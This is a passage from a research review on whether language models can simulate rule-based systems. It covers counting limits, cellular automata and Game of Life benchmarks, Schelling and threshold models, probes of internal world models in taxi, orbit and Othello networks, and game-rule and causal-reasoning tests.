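Reasoning usually didn't help. In 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that written notes work only if the model can connect them to a place in the text. The model can use "After swap 12, the ball is in the third cup" because it can find swap 12 again, but "37 so far" doesn't help it count a row of a's, because the 37th a looks exactly like the 38th. The model could number the items as it copies them out, but it would have to keep its place while copying. Two models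 that had to copy a row exactly both failed after a few hundred items.

Their object-tracking tests support this explanation. Models followed four objects through a series of swaps, each different from the ones just before and after it. Reasoning increased the number of swaps they could follow in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, but increased counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07.

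Dai and Fan also examined the internal activations of six open-weight models and found that a simple formula could recover the running count from them, most exactly in the early layers. To test whether the models use this information, they replaced the activations for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b then continued from the other row's count, which is good evidence that it keeps an internal count. The other two models for which they report this result did so less often, in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. Beyond the counting limit, a weaker trace of the count remained in the early layers but didn't lead to a correct answer.

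*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports an even wider gap on lists of 3 to 15 common words. A formula applied to one late layer of Qwen 2.5-32B gave the right count at least 75% of the time at every length. At some odd lengths, however, the model's own answers were right at most 25% of the time, and for lists of 11 words it tended to answer 12. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the network contains no information about the state. But researchers can fit a formula that extracts information the model never uses, so replacing activations is the stronger test.

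Whether counting capacity predicts success at other simulations is uncertain. With reasoning off, models with a higher counting capacity also tended to follow more swaps. The correlation was 0.66 across 22 models, but 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. Dai and Fan hypothesize that counting matters more widely.

The connection is more direct for cellular automata. Row 64 of Rule 90 has two live cells with 127 dead ones between them. A model that writes out the row has to produce exactly 127 zeros, with nothing among them to help it keep count, and one zero too many or too few puts a live cell in the wrong place. The median capacity of 50 doesn't apply exactly here, because capacity depends heavily on format. One model counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

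## Experiments on predicting emergent behaviour

Most people who ask about a simulation want to know its overall outcome rather than the value of one cell. For example, they ask whether two groups of residents will separate, or how many people an epidemic will reach. No single rule describes such an outcome, so a language model has to work it out from the rules or recall what people have written about similar systems.

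Researchers also put language models inside agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who each follow a local rule. For example, *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reruns classic agent-based models in this way. Such studies show whether many separate choices by language models add up to realistic social patterns, but not whether a language model can predict those patterns, because the simulation program combines the choices and no language model has to foresee the result.

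### Inferring a rule from five examples

*CELLARC* (Lžičař, 2025) tests prediction with one-dimensional automata whose cells have two to six colours. Each task gives the model five pairs of rows, in which the second row is what the first becomes after a fixed number of steps, from one to three. The model must infer the rule from these examples and write what a sixth row becomes.

The examples rarely settle every case. If cells have five colours and a rule depends on three cells, there are 125 possible neighbourhoods, but five rows of 13 cells show at most 65 of them. A model can fill some gaps if the rule has a regular form. In a totalistic rule, for example, a cell's new colour depends only on the sum of the colours in its neighbourhood, so 1-2-3 and 2-2-2 give the same result.

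The paper is inconsistent about the size of these gaps. It states that the examples cover at least half of the neighbourhoods in the final row, but elsewhere it gives averages of about 37% and 20% for the two test sets. Even a perfect reasoner might therefore have to guess some cells.

The first test set resembles the 95,000 tasks that Lžičař used to train small models. The second contains the most chaotic rules with the least helpful examples. The table shows the percentage of individual cells that each method got right.

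| Method | Tasks per set | Similar to training | Harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 100 | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| Small transformer trained on such tasks | The same 100 | 61.2% | 28.1% |
| The same transformer | 1,000 | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| Lookup table built from the five examples | 1,000 | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Always the commonest colour | 1,000 | 50.4% | 28.2% |

Without any training on these tasks, GPT-5 was only about one point ahead of a transformer with roughly 10 million parameters on the first set, but 20 points ahead on the harder set. The most-common-colour method gets only 28.2% on the harder set, so GPT-5 must have picked up some regularities in rules that nobody had described to it. On the first set, according to Lžičař, its advantage over the lookup table came largely from threshold rules and linear rules. In a linear rule, such as the two-colour Rule 90, the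 new colour is a weighted sum of the old ones that wraps round at the number of colours.

These tasks test rule inference much more than emergence. They run for at most three steps, so each cell depends on only a small stretch of the starting row, and large patterns have no time to form.

### Why most cells can be right and most rows wrong

A per-cell score is also a poor guide to how often a model gets a whole row right. A typical CellARC row has 13 cells. If GPT-5 had an independent 62.3% chance on each, it would get a whole row right about 0.2% of the time. But it would have the same average if it got every cell right in 24% of the tasks and 50.4% of the cells right in the rest. Lžičař gives no whole-row score for GPT-5, so its real success rate could be close to 0.2%, close to 24%, or higher.

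Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, measured both scores for small networks they trained from scratch. Each network received eight successive states of an 8 × 8 grid and had to predict the next eight, a total of 512 cells. The rule was not in its training data, so the network had to infer it from those eight states.

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but only 18.9% of whole runs. LifeGPT, a transformer design from earlier work, predicted 99.8% of cells and 64.2% of runs correctly. If mistakes were independent, the p^n formula would give almost no correct runs for the first network and about 36% for the second. The actual rates are higher because the mistakes cluster in some runs, but the per-cell score still greatly overstates how often a whole run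 is correct.

The same convolutional network made no mistakes when the rule was always the Game of Life, but it struggled to find an unfamiliar rule. A small transformer had the same trouble and completed only 25.8% of runs. When Guo and Liu added the state of each cell's neighbourhood one step earlier to that cell's token, it completed 99.9%. The best of their larger transformers without this change completed 85.6%. The added information had already been available to the small transformer, but it hadn't reliably learned to connect a situation with what followed it. These networks are tiny and weren't trained on ordinary text, so the figures don't carry over to chatbots. The results agree with those from HalluWorld and Grid-Bench, which suggested that finding a rule is harder than applying a known one.

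### Learning the Game of Life and Langton's ant

The Game of Life is another case where networks can represent a rule but often fail to learn it. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the weights of a 25-weight network by hand so that it computed one step of the game perfectly. They then trained 64 copies from random starting weights on a million boards each, and three learned the rule. None of the smallest possible networks learned to predict two or more steps at once.

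In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) designed a single training board that contained the most informative patterns. For one version of the smallest network, training on this board instead of random ones raised the success rate with most training methods, in one case from 60% to 95%, but lowered it with two. Even so, no network of minimal size learned to predict three or more steps. These are historical results about deliberately small networks, and Springer and Kenyon found that larger ones learned to predict one or two steps much more often.

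*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) compared two much larger models already trained on general data, the video generator CogVideoX1.5-5B and the language model Qwen3-4B. Both received extra training on a small number of before-and-after grids, as images for the video model and as text for the language model. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

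Some of the tests used Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of 0s and 1s. It turns right on a 0 and left on a 1, flips that cell and moves one cell forward.

| System | Training examples | Video model | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of Life | 30 | 96% | 63% |
| Langton's ant, 2 steps | 100 | 100% | 99% |
| Langton's ant, 5 steps | 100 | 88% | 39% |
| Langton's ant, 10 steps | 1,000 | 98% | 47% |
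| Rule 30 | 50 | 55% | 83% |
| Rule 90 | 100 | 99% | 27% |
| Rule 150 | 50 | 1% | 97% |

The video model needed fewer examples on the two-dimensional grids, and its advantage with the ant grew with the number of steps. Results on the one-dimensional rules were mixed. With more training, the language model caught up. It predicted every Game of Life grid correctly after 300 examples, and 93% of the ten-step ant grids after 5,000. Its early failures therefore reflect too little training rather than a fixed limit.

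After 100 examples it got 97% of Rule 30 rows right but 27% of Rule 90 rows. The mathematics might suggest the reverse, because Rule 90 has the good shortcut. A shortcut known to mathematicians evidently doesn't make a rule easy for a network to learn.

Langton's ant also has a well-known emergent behaviour. After a long period of apparent disorder, it starts to build a repeating diagonal track called a highway. A person who has read about the highway can describe it without tracing any of the ant's steps. The tests stopped at ten steps, so they measured only the ability to trace steps, which doesn't require knowing about the highway.

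*VDAWorld* (2025) gave a large commercial model, Gemini 3.0, six starting boards of the Game of Life with instructions. Its predictions had an average F1 score of 0.83 after one step and 0.735 after nine, where 1 is a perfect match. The score for Google's video generator, Veo 3, fell from 0.617 to 0.178 over the same steps. With only six boards, an average of 0.83 could come from modest errors on all of them or from complete failure on one. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) has a longer version of the task, with grids of up to 64 × 64 cells and up to 20 steps, but its questions are also about the exact grid.

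### Schelling's model and answers from fame

The outcome of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is so well known that a language model could give it without working it out. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version. Agents from two groups occupy cells on a grid that also has empty cells. An agent moves to a randomly chosen empty cell if the share of its neighbours from its own group is below a threshold. The textbook result is that even a modest preference for similar neighbours can separate the groups across the whole grid.

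"Yes" is therefore a good guess when the question is whether the groups will separate, but a question about particular settings needs more than that guess. A version with four red and four blue agents on a ring is small enough to work out by hand. Each agent checks the cell on either side, and an agent with no neighbours is discontent.

| Threshold | Cells in the ring | Can all agents be content? | Average share of similar neighbours if they are |
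| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9 | Yes | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 9 | No | Never happens |
| 0.7 | 10 | Yes, but only with the groups fully apart | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, an agent with two neighbours is satisfied if at least one of them is similar. The agents can settle in pairs (RRBBRRBB and an empty cell) or in two solid blocks (RRRRBBBB and an empty cell). The final degree of separation depends on the random moves.

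At 0.7, an agent can't accept any neighbour from the other group. A ring with one red block and one blue block has two borders, and a single empty cell can separate the groups at only one of them. The red and blue agents who meet at the other border are discontent. When either of them moves to the empty cell, red and blue touch there instead, so the movement never stops even though the groups stay together. With a second empty cell, there can be one at each border, and the arrangement can be permanent. The textbook answer doesn't cover this difference between one empty cell and two.

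Larger grids need a computer. Blando and colleagues use a 20 × 20 grid with 80% of the cells occupied, a threshold of 0.7 and a minority of 20%. If agents start in random positions and look at the eight surrounding cells, simple probability shows that about 76% of the majority but less than 1% of the minority are content at the start. This calculation doesn't show what happens after hundreds of moves, when the positions are no longer random.

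Such a question also needs a baseline. With a 20% minority, on average about 68% of an agent's neighbours are similar before anyone moves, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An answer of "about 70% similar" would therefore describe almost no segregation, even though it sounds like a lot. Because both the starting positions and the moves are random, the correct answer can't be determined from a single run. Blando and colleagues track the share of satisfied agents by averaging over many runs until the estimate is precise enough.

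### The missing tests

The studies above test whether a language model can predict exact rows and grids a few steps ahead. None tests whether it can predict the aggregate outcome of an unfamiliar system, such as the final level of segregation at an unusual threshold, and none directly tests epidemic models or systems with stocks and feedback. CivWorldBench comes closer, but its questions also cover many other things. Other tests may exist, particularly for epidemics, which have a large research literature. A CellARC score can't replace such tests, because a model might predict an average well despite getting half of the cells wrong, or misjudge a large population despite following every step of a small grid.

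Questions about stocks and flows would make a good test because the obvious answer is often wrong. *SDGym* (2023) defines a stock as something that accumulates and a flow as the rate at which a stock changes. Suppose a tap adds 10 litres to a bath in the first minute, 9 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, while 5 litres drain out every minute. The tap runs fastest in the first minute, but the water keeps rising until the end of the fifth. A model that only associates a high inflow with a high level would put the peak too early.

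### When a total is easier than the details

Some aggregate questions can be answered without a simulation, even if the exact state is hard to find. Questions about conserved quantities are the clearest case. If every flow leaves one stock and enters another, the total never changes, as *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (2022) points out. In a simple epidemic model with no births, deaths or travel, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people always add up to the same population. The total can change if people can enter or leave.

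Averages can also be easier to predict than exact values. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A tiny error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so a prediction of the exact value after 50 steps is usually worthless. Yet the long-run average is 0.5 for almost every starting value. This shortcut gives only the average, and some totals vary less smoothly, such as the live-cell counts of Rule 90.

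An equilibrium is a state that stays the same once the system reaches it. Finding where inflow equals outflow is often enough to identify one, but it doesn't show whether the system will ever get there, which can depend on delays. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) treats accumulation and the delays it causes as essential to how real systems behave.

Suppose a room is at 21 degrees and its heating system should keep it at 20. Each minute, the controller corrects the temperature by the full gap it has measured. If its reading is current, the room reaches 20 degrees after one minute and stays there. If the reading is a minute old, and the room was also at 21 degrees a minute ago, the temperature goes 21, 20, 19, 19, 20, 21 and repeats that cycle forever. The equilibrium is 20 degrees in both cases, but with the delayed reading the room never settles there.

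Small differences can also decide the outcome. In the Game of Life, a row of three live cells on an otherwise empty board alternates between horizontal and vertical forever. If an end cell is removed, the other two die at the next step. Averaging doesn't help with a question like "will anything survive?", because the answer depends on exactly which cells are alive.

Thresholds cause similar trouble in models of people. In the simplest epidemic model, with a very large population and few initial cases, almost nobody catches the disease if each case would infect an average of 0.9 others in a fully susceptible population. If that average is 1.1, about 18% of people eventually catch it, and if it is 1.3, about 42% do. A formula gives these shares, so predicting them doesn't always require a simulation, but extending the trend from averages below 1 gives the wrong answer.

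*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) lists among the field's classics the related finding that individual thresholds can produce sharply different levels of participation. The best-known example is sociologist Mark Granovetter's imagined riot, which begins with 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, one will join if at least one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first person riots alone, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

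Both outcomes are in textbooks, so a language model could recall them. But the question is less familiar if we make the same small change elsewhere in the crowd. If the person who needed 40 others now needs 41, the riot stops at 40 people.

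## Tests of whether a model has learned the process or only its usual outputs

A language model that answers 40 for the altered crowd has probably followed the thresholds, because the textbook outcomes it could have recalled are 100 and 1. Most questions don't distinguish calculation from recall this clearly. A model can name a legal next move, or a planet's next position, without tracking everything that determines it. Researchers have tested whether models do track these things, and the results seem to conflict. Some found a nearly complete representation of the game board inside a network trained only on lists of moves, while others found that a network that gave excellent driving directions had an impossible street map.

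### Why a legal next move proves little

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified game of Connect-4 to show how a model can do well on a test of its outputs without learning the process. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a row of four doesn't end the game. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. It would get an almost perfect score on a test of next moves without keeping track of the discs at all.

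The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about finite automata, suggests a better test. Two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are legal after both. If the states differ, some continuation must be legal after only one of them, but it may be very long. Suppose two boards have columns that can hold 1,000 discs, and are identical except that the first column contains three discs on one board and five on the other. Any sequence of 995 moves that is legal on one board is also legal on the other. The difference shows only if the players drop 996 discs into the first column, because the last disc fits on the first board but not on the second.

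Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this idea:

- Compression uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after both.
- Distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. The model should find the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that it finds, and precision is the share of the differences it proposes that are real.

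On the compression measure, a pair of histories scores 0 if the model treats even one tested continuation differently after one history than after the other. A low score therefore shows that mismatches are common, but not how large they are.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy"), and random walks. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

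All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers also fitted a probe, a formula like the one that read running counts, to the networks' internal activations. It identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

They then added detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

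| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Shortest-path texts average about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips have one. Given the drop from 99% to 69%, the network seems to have failed on almost every trip that included a detour.

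Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their procedure added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The map from the random-walk network still had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

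But the network with this strange map handled detours very well until they affected 75% of turns, when its share of valid routes fell to 74%. So a network can have an incoherent map and still produce valid routes reliably under many conditions. The training data for the other two networks never included a car leaving a sensible route, which may explain much of their failure. This gap also partly explains their low distinction scores. The test counts a turn as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and training on shortest paths would tend to push legal but pointless turns below that threshold.

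These networks had learned only directions. To test general language models, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" fix the same seating, so a model should accept or reject any further statement in the same way after either pair of clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53. Both models are now old, but GPT-4's result shows that a model can solve all the finished puzzles and still treat equivalent sets of clues differently.

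### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Another test is to give the model a new task that depends on the same state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias means the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when it has little data.

One of the simpler cases is a corridor with five cells. A network first learns to predict legal steps to the left or right. The researchers then give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, train the network briefly on 100 labelled histories, and have it predict the labels of new histories. If the network organises its knowledge around position, it should give the same label to any two histories that end in the same cell. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels.

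A transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, both predicted legal steps perfectly. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating histories that end in the same cell alike and 0.68 for telling apart histories that end in different cells. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The best-known part of the study is about planets. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet.

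The model's force predictions were poor. To see what law the predictions implied, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to predictions from a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

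The results show that no single correct law governed the network's answers on the new task. But the odd formulas don't show that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a formula search always returns something, and if the predictions are bad, the formula partly describes their errors. The successful comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that method was given the state that the network would have had to work out.

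In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. A probe of the trained network recovered positions only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such imprecise positions make it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

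Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up. When the networks received 100 past positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they received only two, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

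Basic mechanics explains why two positions are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two of a planet's positions has to compute the acceleration or something equivalent. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and the networks that did this made more accurate long-range predictions. This shortcut works for one planet orbiting one sun, but its predictions would be wrong if a second large planet pulled on the first.

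This reply shows that a transformer can represent the force when its design leaves few alternatives. Because the reply relies on probes, it doesn't show whether the network would use the force on a new task, which the 2025 study tested.

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with general language models. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, labelling the forces only "Outcome". The models had to predict the remaining forces, and most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law is in any physics textbook, so the models probably struggled either to recognise where it applied or to do the arithmetic. The trial covered only five solar systems, which is too few to determine which of these caused the errors.

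### Boards inside Othello networks

The main evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a game in which a player captures lines of the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves without telling it the rules or the shape of the board. Probes could then read the colour of the disc on most squares from the network's activations. The researchers also edited the activations to change a disc's colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The editing is the stronger evidence, as in the counting experiments.

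The follow-up *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work by training seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. It reports that the models learned similar features of the board, and that matching those features to the board without supervision was up to 99% accurate.

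The 2024 tests partly support this. Vafa and colleagues applied their two measures to the original Othello networks. The network trained on randomly generated games did well on both measures, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both, though the two had scored about equally on standard tests. When their moves were altered, the first still played almost perfectly and the second failed immediately. As with the taxi routes, random data worked better, perhaps because it covers many states that sensible players and drivers never reach.

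### Following cups in two different ways

Researchers have found both the state of shuffled objects inside language models and part of the method the models use to track it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some already trained on ordinary text, to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles. They then replaced parts of the models' internal activations and recorded which replacements changed the answer.

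The networks combined neighbouring shuffles instead of following them one at a time, much like the pairing shortcut known from theory. Some also used the fact that swapping two objects always turns an "even" arrangement into an "odd" one, or the reverse. Counting swaps rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects but doesn't show where any object is. These networks worked out whether the arrangement was odd or even first, and the rest later.

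Both kinds of network were accurate up to about the length of their training examples and then failed abruptly. The odd-or-even kind got the arrangement wrong first but stayed right for longer about whether it was odd or even, so it can give a wrong answer that still satisfies part of the rule. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a network learned.

A newer benchmark, StateBench, tests whether current general models can follow updates over much longer texts. Its paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), distinguishes four kinds of update:

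| Update | Example | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed value | x is always 4 | Find the value |
| Overwriting | x becomes 4, later x becomes 2 | Find the latest value |
| Change based on itself | x becomes x + 5 | Include every change since the last known value |
| Swap | x and y trade values | Follow each value from variable to variable |

All four versions of a problem come from the same sequence, so they have the same number of variables and updates. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two versions. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the text was between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. A model can handle the first two versions by looking up the right line, so success on them is weak evidence that it tracks a changing state.

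Smaller general models did much better on the same sequence when it was written as plain statements in a familiar test format than when it was written as changes to named spreadsheet cells. A model with one general procedure for updating a state shouldn't be so sensitive to wording.

### How a partial internal model fits both findings

Probes and consistency tests set very different standards. If errors are independent, a probe that reads each of Othello's 64 squares correctly 99% of the time gets the whole board right only about 53% of the time. A network could therefore contain a lot of information about the board and still treat two move sequences that lead to the same position differently.

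A model may also lack information that rarely matters during training. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to write out the board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough of the board to predict the next move. They also tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed.

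Learning to predict moves still helped the transformer learn to identify whether black or white had more discs. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The number of discs doesn't determine which moves are legal, so the transformer must have learned more about the board than just the legal moves.

Asking whether a network has an internal model is therefore too coarse, because it can track some parts of the state, for some histories, well enough for some tasks. The taxi network usually tracked the car's location but couldn't recover from a detour, and a cup-shuffling network could still track whether the number of swaps was odd or even after it had lost track of where the cups were.

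### Unfamiliar games and disguised words

General language models are also harder to test because they may have memorized the system. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tried to separate memory from rule-following. General Game Playing is a research field that uses a formal language to describe any game as a set of facts and rules. One rule might be that if a player moves a piece off a square, the square is blank in the next state. A program can apply the rules exactly, so it can check every answer.

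In February 2026 they reported testing four models on 35 games. The models had to produce the next state, list all legal moves, or give the state after several moves. In one task, the models chose the moves themselves. The researchers also disguised the rules by replacing meaningful names such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings, numbered terms ("term1", "term2") or unrelated dictionary words. The table shows how often an answer was exactly right.

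| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Five moves of the model's own and the final state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| The same, random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
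| The same, numbered terms | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| The same, dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The best model could apply one step of an explicit rule very reliably. Listing all legal moves was harder, because leaving out a single move makes the answer wrong. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state correctly 85% of the time but listed every legal move only 15% of the time.

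Świechowski and colleagues call the effect of the disguises mild and conclude that strong models can follow rules without familiar words. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got more than half of the answers exactly right under every disguise. But GPT-OSS 120B came close to needing familiar names, since it lost about four-fifths of its correct answers even with the mildest disguise.

The loss reflects more than memory, however, because meaningful names also make it easier to keep track of what each symbol stands for, even in a game the model has never seen. Either memory or easier tracking could explain why the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro between original games and games with numbered terms grew from 8.9 percentage points after one move to 18.1 after ten. Every model's scores fell most with dictionary words, which suggests that the words' ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. Formatting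 also affected the scores, since an answer with misplaced brackets could score zero even if the model had the right facts.

Some mistakes show more directly how usual outputs can displace the stated rules. A game called "farmers" has no rules that make a player who buys or grows one kind of goods lose any other kind, though common sense would suggest two such rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked about the rules, but in the tests the models predicted states as if the missing rules were there. In another game, which allowed only horizontal and vertical moves, models sometimes suggested diagonal ones.

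The reverse happened in some versions of checkers. The rules list the white squares only in the starting state, and any fact that no rule renews disappears after one move. The white squares should therefore have disappeared, but the models kept them and got the state wrong. In all these cases, the answers fit an ordinary game better than the game described in the question.

Świechowski and colleagues also related accuracy to 40 features of the games. All four models were less accurate on games with more rules for producing the next state, with correlations from −0.43 to −0.60. They were also less accurate on games with deeper chains of rules that depend on other rules. Llama 3.3 70B did much better on games in which facts are only ever added, as when players fill a noughts-and-crosses board (correlation 0.71).

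The paper concludes that each model has its own bottleneck, such as depth for Gemini 2.5 Pro and length for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with depth (−0.53) is almost the same as its correlation with number of rules (−0.49), and with 35 games, the 95% interval for the depth correlation runs from about −0.73 to −0.24.

### Causal questions about invented things

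Researchers have also used made-up words to test causal reasoning. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. A model can correctly answer that banning ice cream won't prevent drownings by recalling this common textbook example. Suppose instead that zorb causes both flin and drap, that flin has no effect on drap, and that drap is present in 80% of cases with flin and 20% of cases without it. If asked whether removing flin would make drap less common, the model should again answer no, but it has to use the stated causes rather than recall the answer.

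Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models mostly repeat causal statements from their training text. On this view, a model can be right about smoking and cancer without being able to work out the effect of an intervention. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tested this with questions whose answers follow from a stated causal diagram and probabilities. Some questions used ordinary stories, some contradicted common sense, and some used invented words. GPT-4 answered about 62% of the yes/no questions correctly, and about 70% with a prompt that led it through the formal steps.

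The model's accuracy was similar for ordinary stories and invented words. This counts against the idea that it was merely repeating known facts, but is hardly evidence of reliable reasoning, since guessing would give about 50%. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) replied to the parrot argument on practical grounds, arguing that causal knowledge taken from text is useful in itself, for example for suggesting which causes an analyst should consider.

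The reply about usefulness holds only partly for simulations. Remembered facts can suggest what might affect a bath or an epidemic, but they can't give the result of an intervention when the rules are new. The farmers game shows that a sensible remembered fact can even produce the wrong state. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with random strings count against the parrot argument, because they show that a model can apply unfamiliar-looking rules for several steps. Those tests stated the rules of change explicitly, so they don't settle whether the model could also infer causes from data.

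### Stitching together fragments

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) suggests that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to fragments of computations seen in training, so they can be right without a general method. For example, a model that has never seen 47 × 36 may have seen "7 times 6 is 42, write 2 and carry 4" many times.

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) represented each problem as a graph of its intermediate results and looked for pieces of those graphs in the training examples. Models were more often right when larger pieces of the computation had appeared in training. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and models trained on small multiplications failed on larger ones.

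Later work supports parts of this account. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found "bags of heuristics" in networks trained on Othello and in language models doing arithmetic. A bag of heuristics is a collection of narrow rules that each cover some cases. StateBench's transformers, trained on sequences of up to 256 updates, also failed on much longer ones of the same kind. But failure on long problems doesn't prove that a model matches fragments, because a model that has learned a correct method also fails on them if it has too few layers or a small error rate per step.

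The cup-shuffling networks show that memorized fragments can sometimes add up to real computation. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways to combine two shuffles of five objects. A network that has learned all of them and applies them in the right order can correctly follow any list its layers can handle, including lists it has never seen, even if each step comes from memory. Its accuracy depends on whether the learned pieces cover every case and fit together correctly.

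## Studies of whether models know when they cannot work out the answer

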